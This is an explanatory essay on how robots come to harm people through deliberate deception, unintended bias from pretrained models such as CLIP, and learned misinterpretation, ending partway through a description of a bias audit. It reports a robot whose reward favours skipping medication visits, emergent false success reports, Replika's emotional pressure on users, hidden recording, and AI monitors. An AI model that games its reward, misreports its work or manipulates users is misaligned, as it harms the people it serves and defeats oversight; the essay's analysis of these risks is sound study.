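# Deliberate Deception, Unintended Bias and Learned Misinterpretation as Sources of Harm from Robots

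## Three ways a robot can come to harm the people around it

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, hospital delivery carts and many of the newer factory arms. Makers design social robots to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or movement. Embodied AI is the broader term for any AI system that acts through a physical or simulated body. All of these machines can hurt, neglect or mislead the people near them. A person may intend the harm, the robot may serve one group of people worse than another although nobody wanted it to, or it may draw a wrong conclusion from what it sees and hears while working.

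Suppose a care robot works in the flat of an elderly man. Every morning at eight it should bring him a heart tablet, and on most mornings it fails to. At least three explanations fit:

- Someone programmed the robot to neglect him.
- The robot's person detector, the software that finds people in camera images, works poorly on people who look or sit as he does. The robot looks into the room, finds nobody and leaves.
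- The robot learned to stay away. In the first weeks the man waved his hand irritably when it rolled in, and it took the gesture to mean that he wanted to be left alone.

A visitor who finds the tablets still in their box needs the robot's records and some deliberate tests to tell which explanation is right; watching the robot for a morning is not enough. The difference matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. For example, retraining the detector won't fix a line of code that makes the robot skip his door.

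### Sensing, deciding, acting and learning

A learning robot repeats the same loop. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors deliver raw signals, and perception software turns them into an estimate of the situation, such as "one person, seated, by the window". The robot then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Jiménez Schlegl's *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* describes a policy as the selection of an action as a function of the current state. In symbols, a = π(s), where s is the state, a the action and π the policy. Motors carry out the action. The robot, or a server that its maker runs, then uses the outcome to adjust the policy or the perception software.

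Engineers can write a policy by hand ("at eight o'clock, if there is a person in the room, carry the tablet to the person; otherwise return to the charger"), but increasingly the robot learns it. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a reward after each one, a number that training adjusts the policy to increase. The goal is usually to maximize a long-run total in which later rewards count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. No teacher has to be present during training, but a person still shapes the result, as Jiménez Schlegl points out, because the designer decides which features of the world count towards the reward and how.

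An example with invented numbers shows how much that decision matters. Suppose the designers of the care robot award 1 point for each tablet the man takes and subtract 2 points for each gesture that the software classes as annoyed. He takes the tablet at every visit but waves his hand at six visits out of ten. A visit then earns an average of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points, while staying on the charger earns 0, so the robot gets a higher reward for leaving him without medicine. Visiting earns more than staying on the charger only if he waves at fewer than half the visits. The designers did not think to include a penalty for missed doses, which would have changed the calculation.

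A robot can also infer a reward by watching an expert and finding one that would explain the expert's behaviour, as described in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, a survey of the field by Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022). This is a form of reward inference, which means using demonstrations, corrections or ratings to work out what a person wants. Reward inference depends on a human model, the robot's assumptions about how a person's behaviour reflects what they want. For example, a robot might assume that people wave at things they dislike, and so misread a man who waves to say "put it over there".

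Few developers train every part of a robot from scratch. Many start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset. The care robot's person detector might well have come from a company that didn't design it for care robots and whose training photographs showed few people in wheelchairs or under blankets.

The three sources of harm enter the loop at different places. A malicious programmer can interfere at any step by writing a rule into the policy, skewing the reward, corrupting the training data or sending a command later. Bias typically comes from the data and design choices that determined the perception software and the policy before the robot reached the flat. Misread gestures arise during sensing and learning, once the robot is working there.

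### Two questions that separate the sources

An investigator can classify a case by asking whether anyone intended the harm or the false belief, and whether the error was present before deployment or came from data the robot gathered itself.

The question about intent identifies two practices, malicious programming and deceptive design. Malicious programming is code, training or commands that someone put into a robot to cause harm. Deceptive design is the use of features that a maker or operator chose to give people a false belief. If the care robot's maker scripted it to report "tablet taken" to the man's daughter every morning, whether or not he took it, that is deceptive design. If the robot sends the same report because a sensor registered an empty saucer as a swallowed pill, the daughter has the same false belief, but nobody has deceived her. Training may also favour robots that report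 success, so that false reports become common although no designer chose them. This is called emergent deception, and it falls awkwardly between the other two cases.

A robot can do harm even if no one intended it. In *Unintended Consequences of Biased Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Righetti, Madhavan and Chatila (2019) reject the common-sense assumption that robots will serve everyone equally well "as long as engineers are not malicious". They note that a growing body of work shows algorithms discriminating in ways their makers neither intended nor expected.

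Londoño and colleagues call a model biased if it systematically and unfairly favours some individuals or groups over others, whether deliberately or by accident. Unintended bias is narrower. It is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, introduced through data, design or objective without anyone intending it. A detector that misses people in wheelchairs twice as often as people on their feet is biased. A single miss, such as failing to detect one man on a dark morning, is an error. A bug that makes the robot skip the eight o'clock dose for every resident is an ordinary defect, neither bias nor malice.

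A robot can become biased even when its training data doesn't record which group a person belongs to. Londoño and colleagues describe a robot that learns to move through a building from recordings of how people walk. The recordings don't label gender, but men's and women's paths may differ in ways that no human viewer would notice, and the model can learn the difference and act on it. Londoño and colleagues sort the sources of bias into four levels: the data, the model, the way an organisation deploys and operates it, and the social conditions around the whole process.

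Finally, learned misinterpretation is a wrong conclusion that a learning system draws from data it gathers itself, by sensing or by interacting with people. Robots in homes can hardly avoid this risk. Jiménez Schlegl observes that a manufacturer can supply basic skills, but a domestic robot still has to adapt to the layout of its home and the wishes and whims of the people living there.

Both questions have borderline cases. A maker might know that its detector misses one wheelchair user in three and ship it anyway to meet a deadline. The maker does not want anyone to miss a dose, but expects that some will. Whether this harm counts as intended depends on whether intent means wanting an outcome or merely foreseeing it. Timing can also be unclear. The detector fails in the man's flat long after delivery, but its error counts as entering before deployment because it was already there when the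 robot arrived. The distinction is harder to draw if the maker retrains the detector on images from thousands of homes and sends out the new version, because what one robot gathered in use is then part of what another starts with.

The three sources of harm also combine, as they do in the care robot. Its detector misses the man on half of all mornings. When the robot does arrive, it is late, and he is cross and waves at it. The robot learns from the waving that he dislikes visits, so it comes less often and collects fewer observations that could correct the mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's actions shape the data from which it then learns. The sales department has seen the test results but still advertises reliable service to every resident. A single missed tablet can therefore involve unintended bias, learned misinterpretation and deception. Each label would be accurate,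 but an investigator who stopped at one would leave the other two faults in place.

### Earlier ways of sorting the causes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made an early attempt to classify the routes to harmful AI in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). His grid of eight cells has columns for the cause (on purpose, by mistake, the environment, or the system changing independently) and rows for the timing, before or after deployment. It contains both separating questions in an early form and shows that deliberate harm can originate at either stage. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor might sabotage software during development, and after release someone might hack it, order it to do harm or lie to it.

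The grid is less useful for the other two sources. A system that mishears a spoken command falls under mistakes after deployment, while one that picks up bad habits from bad data falls under independent change. Yampolskiy's example of the latter is IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer that started swearing. Bias against groups of people has no cell of its own. Yampolskiy grants that most of the problems he lists would fit more than one cell. He also argues that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. That is a fair point about the worst case, but it does not show that malice is the most likely cause of a given failure. Several of his other pathways, such as an AI extracted from an alien radio signal, are speculation.

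Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), at MIT and several partner institutions, built *The AI Risk Repository* on Yampolskiy's grid. They collected risks from other people's classifications, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They code each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent and timing. "Intentional" means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so harm from the maker who knowingly shipped the weak detector would arguably count as intentional. Their explanatory notes contrast an AI system that someone programmed to deceive with one that inadvertently develops bias from incomplete training data, a distinction very close to the one discussed here.

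AI systems currently account for 42% of the risks, humans for 38%, and an "other" category for 20%. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each, and intent is unclear in the other 30%. Some 13% of the risks arise before deployment, 62% after it, and 25% at both stages or at no stated time. When Slattery and colleagues combine the three variables, the largest group is humans intentionally causing harm after deployment, at 18%, followed by AI systems unintentionally causing harm after deployment, at 14%. Humans cause harm before deployment in about 5% of the risks, intentionally in 2% and unintentionally in 3%.

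These figures count how often writers of risk frameworks mention a kind of risk, not how likely it is. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity. The shares have also changed as the collection has changed. At launch, ITPro, in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, reported 51% for AI systems and 34% for humans. The figures also depend on the wording of each source, because the coders followed each document's own presentation. The same flaw points to a human cause before deployment if a document describes developers choosing poor training data, but to an AI cause after deployment if it describes an AI system discriminating against its users. The low figure for harm before deployment may therefore hide a good deal of inherited bias. The researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

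A third scheme comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and its purpose is different. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people at most cognitive tasks. They distinguish four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
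- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

This classification adds a question about the machine's own state, namely whether the system in some sense "knew", but it has no place for a dishonest maker. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all defined against the developer's intent, so a robot that deceives people exactly as its developer wished fits none of them. It does not fit the structural area either, because that one developer could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. Shah and colleagues do say that their areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

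None of these researchers discusses the care robot. Applying their definitions to it gives roughly the following.

| Explanation | Yampolskiy | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker programmed the neglect | On purpose, before deployment | Human, intentional, before deployment | No matching area |
| The detector works poorly on people like him | By mistake, before deployment, with no mention of groups | Unintentional; entity and timing depend on the wording | Mistake, or possibly misalignment |
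| The robot misread his gestures | By mistake or independently, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Mistake, though weeks of neglect are hardly a "short sequence" |

The detector's place in the last column is uncertain because of a footnote in which Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing. Under it, a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias counts as misaligned. They also set mistakes aside for the rest of their paper, because they expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to keep mistakes from causing harm on the scale of humanity. That is reasonable for their purpose, but one man without his heart tablets is far below that scale, and two of the three explanations for his case fall wholly or partly under the mistakes they set aside.

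### What a body adds

The three classifications contain little about physical bodies. Yampolskiy opens with a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who attributes the hazard of AI mainly to the sophistication of the program and not to any actuators, the motors and grippers through which a machine moves things. Shah and colleagues measure general intelligence by performance on non-physical tasks. Most of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected either leave the type of AI undefined or deal with some form of software, most often language models. By contrast, Londoño and colleagues compare robot learning directly with ordinary machine learning. They write that both raise concerns about bias, and that robots also raise concerns about personal boundaries, comfort and safety during physical contact.

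The most obvious harm that robots add to those of chatbots is physical injury. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, someone still has to read the answer, believe it and open the bottle, and may notice the error at any of those steps. A robot that picks out the wrong tablet and hands it to someone removes most of those steps, and one whose gripper closes too hard on a person's wrist removes all of them.

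A robot's body also carries sensors into private rooms. A robot that has to find a man in his bedroom must take a camera in with it, which gives a malicious operator a view that no website could offer. Even when nobody intends harm, the data is easy to misread, because people who are half asleep, in pain or undressed do not gesture the way they do in a laboratory. The robot may also be alone with the man, with nobody there to correct it.

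People may also have too little time to react. A gripper moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres in a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long a person takes to react to something they see. Learning on the job makes this worse, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to experiment. Jiménez Schlegl describes a common strategy in which the robot usually takes the action it currently rates best, but takes a random one with some small probability. At a probability of 5%, a robot that makes 200 decisions a day takes about ten random actions daily. These are harmless in a simulator, but in a kitchen a single one may be enough to injure a man with poor balance standing nearby.

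Safeguards designed for software do not always work for robots. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, a separate AI system that checks actions and, when unsure, rejects them or flags them for review. Rejecting a doubtful action usually works for text, where the only result is a missing answer. A robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed cannot safely do the same, because stopping leaves the patient in the air. Shah and colleagues list a related measure against mistakes, a "shield" that verifies that an action is safe before the system takes it. This suits robots better if the definition of "safe" also covers what the robot fails to do. A shield that only checks movements for collisions would not flag a care robot that never leaves its charger.

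## Deception and harm built in on purpose

Suppose the care robot stays on its charger because someone wants it to. The people who might be behind this want quite different things.

The maker may want users to believe something false. A maker that scripts the daily "tablet taken" message wants the man's daughter to keep paying for the subscription, and probably means him no harm. The scheme would fail if she visited more often.

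A maker or an insider may also want to injure someone. An engineer with a grudge could program the robot to skip one man's door, and this would harm him whether or not anyone was deceived. In practice the engineer will probably have to deceive people as well, because a robot that openly neglected a resident would soon be returned. The engineer would then hide the injury with the same kind of false reports that a dishonest maker uses to sell subscriptions. Yampolskiy's grid puts the maker and the engineer in the same cell, for dangers introduced on purpose before deployment, although only the engineer wants the man to suffer.

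Even when a robot is sound and its maker honest, an outsider or a user can use it to cause harm. Outsiders can get in through weaknesses in the robot's software, its network connection or the accounts that control it. Users don't have to break in, because they can simply give the robot harmful instructions. A landlord can tell a cleaning robot to film the guests, and a relative who stands to inherit can tell a care robot to stay out of the patient's bedroom.

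### What a robot can deceive people about

Most writing on deliberate wrongdoing through social robots concerns deception, and much of it uses a classification from John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020). Danaher defines robot deception as the use of a signal (a sentence, a gesture, a facial feature) in a way that violates what people normally expect of such signals and serves an ulterior end. That end may belong to the robot or to a third party, such as its manufacturer. Danaher takes the idea of an ulterior end from earlier work by Isaac and Bridewell, who considered only what robots say. He adds appearance and movement because a robot can mislead people without speaking.

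He then sorts deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that gives a patient a misleading picture of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot that seems to look at people but cannot see anything would be a simple case.
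- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. Danaher borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. A robot can close its eyes to signal that it isn't watching while still observing through cameras elsewhere on its body. People interpret the closed eyes as they would a person's and behave as if they were alone.

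Danaher finds some of the three forms of deception more troubling than others. He would judge a robot's lies about the outside world by the same rules as human lies, and he argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. On the second point he disagrees with critics such as Sherry Turkle, who holds that robots that cry or express concern trick people into seeing a mutual relationship where there is none.

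Danaher bases his argument on a position he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look directly into another mind, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what a partner, a dog or a robot feels. If a robot acts in every respect as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the machine. The test is demanding because the behaviour must be both complete and consistent. Painted eyes should convince nobody that a robot can see, but people can check whether its gaze follows them and whether it can describe their clothes. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its user's interests fails the test because its behaviour is inconsistent.

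A robot's behaviour may be weaker evidence about the robot when the robot is a product. A company can make a robot whimper because its marketing department found that buyers respond to whimpering, which is not why a dog whimpers. We then learn more from the sound about the buyers than about the robot. Danaher accepts that malicious people could exploit hasty conclusions, and he proposes looking at more of the robot's behaviour, but the same company may have designed that behaviour too.

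Danaher judges hidden state deception most harshly and calls it a form of betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a purchase, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, and a betrayer typically serves a third party in secret. Danaher thinks that a companion or care robot can enter a thick relation with its user, particularly if the maker markets it for that role, while a self-driving car or a robot barista probably stays in a thin one. The looking-away robot would therefore do a special wrong if it lived with someone as a companion. Isaac and Bridewell's more general rule, that deception is acceptable when it serves a greater good, would then excuse it less easily.

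Margalit himself suggests that thick relations exist only between people, and Danaher's reply depends on ethical behaviourism. If a robot's friendliness was a sham from the start, there was no friendship to betray. A reader who rejects Danaher's defence of simulated feeling therefore needs another reason to object to the hidden camera. Privacy is an easy one to find, since secret filming violates it whoever does the filming. Danaher also mentions giving robots or their makers a legal duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe to clients.

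He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos a woman through letters that another man presents as his own. The question is useful for the care robot because the false message on the daughter's phone looks the same whether it serves the motives of the maker, the engineer or the greedy relative.

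### How people judge the three forms

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether people who don't work in ethics see the three forms the same way. They recruited participants online and analysed answers from 498 of them. The average age was 37, and most had little experience of robots. Each person read one of three short stories and rated the robot's behaviour.

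In the story about an external state, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but her robot assistant tells her he'll be home soon. In the hidden state story, Alex rents a holiday house where a cleaning robot records video as it works, without Alex's knowledge. In the superficial state story, a robot without feelings helps Anita, a shop employee, carry a couch and remarks that it will be really sore tomorrow. Concerned, Anita tells the robot to stop and asks a colleague to help.

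| Story | Participants | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 169 | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret recording | 161 | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Claim of soreness | 166 | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

(The group sizes add up to 496, two short of the stated total.)

Participants found the lie to Maria and the claim of soreness about equally deceptive, yet on average they approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the claim of soreness. So people's disapproval of a robot's behaviour evidently depends on more than how deceptive they find it. Their explanations support this. When Rosero and colleagues asked how one might justify the robot's behaviour, 58% of the readers of Maria's story gave one of the common reasons, mainly preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only 24% of the readers of Alex's story did so, although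 it mentions a string of nearby robberies that could justify a camera. The standard deviation of the approval scores for Maria's story was 59 points, so a good many readers must have disapproved of the lie.

The study doesn't show that people mind hidden states more than lies about the world, because it used only one story for each form of deception, and the stories differ in other ways, above all in who benefits. The lie protects Maria, whereas the recording seems to serve the owner of the house. If a robot lied to Maria about her bank balance to benefit its maker, that would also be external state deception, but readers would be unlikely to approve of it. People distinguished the three cases, but the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from Danaher's categories.

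The results also bear on Danaher's defence of simulated feeling, though less directly than they seem to. More than half of the readers called the robot's claim of soreness deceptive. Rosero and colleagues had expected these readers to be unsure more often than readers of the other stories, but they were not. However, the readers learned from the story that the robot cannot have feelings, which Danaher thinks nobody can establish independently of behaviour. Real co-workers would have to judge from the robot's remark and movements alone.

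Readers also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In the stories about Maria and Anita, more than three quarters named nobody else. In Alex's story only 20% named nobody else, while 111 of the 161 participants named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the programmer or creator. These counts suggest that readers mostly suspected the person who had put the robot in the house, and so took the story to be about a user who turns a robot against a guest, although it doesn't identify who switched on the recording. Rosero and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that people see hidden state deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot.

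Andres Rosero, the lead author, said in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) that he wanted to study how humanlike design and behaviour could be used to manipulate users. A story read in a few minutes captures little of that manipulation, because people who read about Alex learned of the camera without first spending a week with the robot or growing fond of it.

### Emotional pressure from companion apps

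Companion chatbots send the same kind of signal as the robot that complained of soreness, even though they have no bodies. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, discuss Replika, a chatbot that claims to "love" and "miss" its users. They cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and two co-authors, as a record of Replika using emotional blackmail to persuade people to keep talking. They call this a dark pattern, a manipulative design that exploits a mental bias to push users towards something they don't want.

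Experiments with physical robots give some good reason to think that such appeals can work. Babel and colleagues describe one in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses of how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it referred to its computer vision system. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by adapting its script to their cultural background, and another that drew out intimate information by first telling "secrets" of its own. They also describe how attached users of the chatbot Replika had become by 2023. When Replika stopped engaging in erotic conversation after legal action against the company, the outcry was so strong that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The company later restored the feature for users whose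 relationship with the chatbot predated the legal action.

Babel and colleagues write that Replika's makers designed it to use dark patterns, but a record of its messages shows only what the chatbot wrote, not what its makers intended. A designer may have scripted the guilt-inducing reply. A product team may have compared several versions of the app and kept the one with the longest conversations, without asking why they were long. Or the replies may be emergent deception, a by-product of training that rewarded long conversations. An experiment that compared emotional appeals with a plain goodbye would measure how much longer people stay, but the result would be the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require the company's design documents and test records.

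A company that learns its chatbot is pressuring users and lets it continue is harder to excuse. From then on, the pressure is at least the company's choice, however it first arose.

### Does deception need an intention?

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. If it doesn't, the missing evidence about intent matters less. Standard philosophical definitions rely heavily on the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. Danaher notes that this makes them awkward to apply to robots, because a robot might deceive people about whether it has intentions. His own definition drops conscious intention but keeps the ulterior end. He thinks even a simple algorithm can have such an end, in the sense of an output it works towards.

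In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) start from the perspective of the person deceived. They argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create false beliefs even if nobody intended them to, and they treat blame as a separate question. In their view, deception in social robotics is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whether or not the deceiver profits.

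*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a review by Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), describes two other positions. Sorell and Draper hold that a robot deceives people only when its design explicitly misleads them into believing it is a real human or animal. Mark Coeckelbergh regards deception as something that the user, the robot and the wider setting create together. His *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017) uses stage magic to examine the illusions of talking machines and computer games. A magician's audience contributes to the illusion. The same trick at a cash machine would be theft, but theatregoers buy tickets to be fooled and know from the setting what to expect.

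These positions treat the false report caused by the empty saucer very differently. Sharkey and Sharkey could call it deception, because the robot has given the daughter a false belief, and they would judge it by what happens to her father. Danaher's definition excludes it because it serves no ulterior end. Sorell and Draper's definition also excludes it, because the daughter knows that the robot is a machine. Coeckelbergh would presumably ask what she had learned to expect from the reports and how the maker had presented them.

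Oddly, under Sorell and Draper's definition, a maker who scripts the false report doesn't commit robotic deception either, because the daughter still knows what the robot is. They could reply that the maker deceives her and the robot is only the instrument, as a telephone is in a fraudulent call. That seems right, but their definition then leaves out the kind of fraud a care home has most reason to fear.

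The broad view, which counts any false impression as deception, can include too much. People name their robot vacuum cleaners, so even a plain disc may count as deceptive. Sharkey and Sharkey can answer that this does no harm and so is not wrong. But their use of "deception" still covers malice, carelessness and misunderstanding, which an investigator needs to tell apart. The broad view is the better guide for a designer who wants to protect users, since a man who trusts a false report misses his tablet whether or not anyone lied. Someone deciding whether the maker cheated has to consider intent, which is why deceptive design, unlike deception in general, depends on it.

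### Levels of humanlike pretence

Babel and colleagues try to turn these disputes into something designers can use. Their framework, a preliminary draft for an April 2026 workshop, ranks a system by what it claims about itself. The first claim is likeness to a human, the second adds agency (acting independently towards goals), and the third adds selfhood (a lasting identity with emotions or beliefs of its own).

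- Level 0: the system claims none of these. Examples are vacuuming robots, delivery robots and drones that don't speak.
- Level 1, transparent: the system has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine ("Remember, I am just a robot").
- Level 2, implicit: the system speaks as an agent and doesn't correct users who read more into it. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is at this level.
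- Level 3, explicit: the system claims feelings, desires or a lasting self.

A single sentence can change a robot's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes from Level 0 to Level 3, but if it adds that it is a robot and cannot really love things, it drops to Level 1. Babel and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the standard for most applications. They would accept Level 2 only for a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits, and Level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide or getting a patient to keep up chemotherapy with a line like "I'll be very upset if you don't". They add that Level 3 may already conflict with European law on manipulation.

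Every level requires the consent of the user or a guardian. Babel and colleagues want to obtain it through a conversation about the goals, the permitted methods and the risks, rather than through a clause in a user agreement. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information is enough. People respond to faces and movement from infancy, and they grow attached to film characters they know don't exist. A person may therefore understand exactly what a robot is and still be unable to resist its appeals.

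The framework has two gaps in how it handles deliberate wrongdoing. Babel and colleagues assume that designers mean well, though they acknowledge that not every company seeking revenue does. They also rank a machine only by what it claims to be and ignore what it conceals. The cleaning robot in Alex's holiday house doesn't claim to have feelings or a self, so if it is an ordinary machine that doesn't talk, it belongs at Level 0. Yet readers disapproved of it far more than of the robot that said it would be sore.

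They also treat intent inconsistently. They define deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs, yet they count humanlike design as deception whether or not the designer intended it. The framework works better as a checklist for design meetings than as a test of honesty. A designer should at least be able to explain why the care robot says "I'll be very upset".

### Kind lies and the case against them

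Some deception may benefit the person deceived. Isaac and Bridewell, whose argument Danaher summarises, point out that human conversation depends on small evasions, such as telling a friend whose poem you dislike that it must have taken a lot of work. They argue that a robot meant to get along with people will need some ability to do the same, and that deception is acceptable when its purpose outweighs the ordinary expectation of truthfulness.

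Dementia care provides the most serious examples, because carers already face the choice every day. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, and she expected him back soon. Another carer goes along with a resident's belief that the carer is their office assistant, to avoid disorienting them. Dresser, an ethicist whom Wang and colleagues cite, ranks such practices by seriousness. Distraction and going along with a false belief come first, and outright lies are a last resort to protect the person from harm. Maria's robot lied straight away, although in the story she would probably have asked again if it had ignored her.

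Letting a child win a game is a less serious deception. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts to compare it with deceiving a frustrated older adult to keep them engaged in a pill-sorting exercise. The child's game was Connect Four, in which an adult or a robot could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. The members of the public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care.

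The contrast depended on how badly the older adult and the child were doing. When each had made a single mistake, only the answers under the ethics of care differed significantly between the two situations. When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public's answers and the experts' answers under every theory except social justice theory were significantly stricter about the pills. This makes sense because an undeserved win does a child little harm, whereas a person who wrongly believes they have sorted their pills correctly may take the wrong ones.

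The expert results depend on very few people. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only respondents who answered the two questions differently and calculates how likely such an imbalance would be if both directions were equally probable. The reported value for the ethics of care after one mistake is 0.03125, or 2 × (1/2)⁶, which is what the exact test gives when six experts answered the two questions differently, all in the same direction. With only five such experts, the value would have been 0.0625, which is not significant. The theories without a significant difference may therefore have had too few usable answers to show one.

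Someone also has to decide that a lie is kind. Wang and colleagues observe that carers and researchers usually make this decision in dementia care, and that the few studies that consulted people with dementia relied mostly on their reflections afterwards. They reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met social robots. Only seven describe how staff first introduced the robot. In four, staff clearly identified it as a robot; in two, they left its nature open; and in one, a caregiver introduced it much like a human baby. None of the 26 studies reports that anyone debriefed the participants.

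Many of the studies report benefits worth taking seriously, such as better mood, more conversation or less agitation, although often without a statistically significant measurement. Wang and colleagues suggest that illusions about the robot may produce these effects. Yet they found too little evidence to say which design features deceive people, and staff behaviour makes it harder to separate illusion from honest enjoyment. In one study, staff explained that Paro, a robot seal, had sensors in its whiskers, but they also spoke of it as loving a resident. If that resident felt better, nobody can tell whether the illusion helped or whether a soft, responsive object would have worked just as well without it. A defence of kind lies by robots needs that comparison, because a lie that adds nothing to the benefit is not justified.

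In Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of Chen's co-authors, accepts that deceiving a patient with dementia to help them survive is well meant, even under an ethics of rights, but asks whether that justifies giving a robot the capacity to deceive at all. A human carer who tells Maria that her husband is on his way can judge her mood that evening and stop if she seems to suspect the truth. A maker who builds the same reply into a robot delivers it to every household that buys one, including some where the person asking is only slightly forgetful and will remember the funeral a few hours later. Whoever controls the robot next could also use its capacity to deceive for other purposes, such as falsely telling Maria's daughter that Maria has taken her tablets.

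## Stereotypes that pretrained models carry into a robot's actions

A robot can treat people differently by sex, race or disability even if its developers wrote no rules about any of these. If they build it on a pretrained model, it inherits the associations that model learned from its training data, which the developers have probably never examined. An investigator who searches the code for a malicious instruction will find none, because the bias is in the model's millions of learned parameters.

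Suppose the care robot is told to take the heart tablet to "the patient", and it finds the elderly man with a visitor of about his own age. Unless the robot can recognise the man, it can only go to whichever person its software classes as more like a patient. The software probably learned what patients look like from photographs and captions on the web.

### From web captions to a moving arm

In 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images from the internet to match images to captions. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) lists five robotics papers that build on CLIP, including one on a robot that finds objects around a household. CLIP turns images and text into vectors of the same length, each a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched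 pairs further apart.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As an invented example, let the word "doctor" be (1, 0), one face (0.8, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.8). The first face scores 0.8 and the second 0.6, so the first matches "doctor" better. If web captions mention doctors more often beside pictures of men, training will tend to move the vector for "doctor" closer to those for men's faces. Outsiders can't count these captions because OpenAI keeps CLIP's training data private. Birhane and two co-authors did examine LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions filtered using CLIP, and found racist slurs, pornography and stereotypes.

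CLIPort, one of the five methods, connects these vectors to a robot arm. It works in four steps:

1. A camera view from above gives the policy a colour and depth image of the table.
2. The user types a command, such as "pack the blue ball in the brown box", and CLIP turns it into a vector.
3. The policy combines the image with CLIP's output and predicts one spot to grasp and another to let go.
4. The arm carries out the movement.

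The policy learned how to use CLIP's vectors from demonstrations of tabletop tasks, rather than simply reading off a similarity score. CLIP itself stayed unchanged during this training. This design lets a user name things that never appeared in the demonstrations, but the user can also type "doctor" when there are pictures of faces on the table, and the arm will often move.

OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had put any deployed use out of scope and warned that untested use could be harmful. According to Hundt and colleagues, of the five papers, only the CLIPort paper mentioned the possibility of unchecked bias, and it did so in an appendix. The bias is still unintended, but a developer who has read the warning and skips the test acts much like the maker who ships a detector with a known weakness.

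### An audit with faces on blocks

Hundt and colleagues ran the published CLIPort model in a simulator. In each trial they put two blocks at random places near a robot arm. Each block had a passport-style photograph of a person on all sides, and the two people differed in race, gender or both. The arm had an idealised suction gripper that could hold any object, so failed grips can't explain the results. The robot received a command of the form "pack the … block in the brown box" and could make up to three moves.

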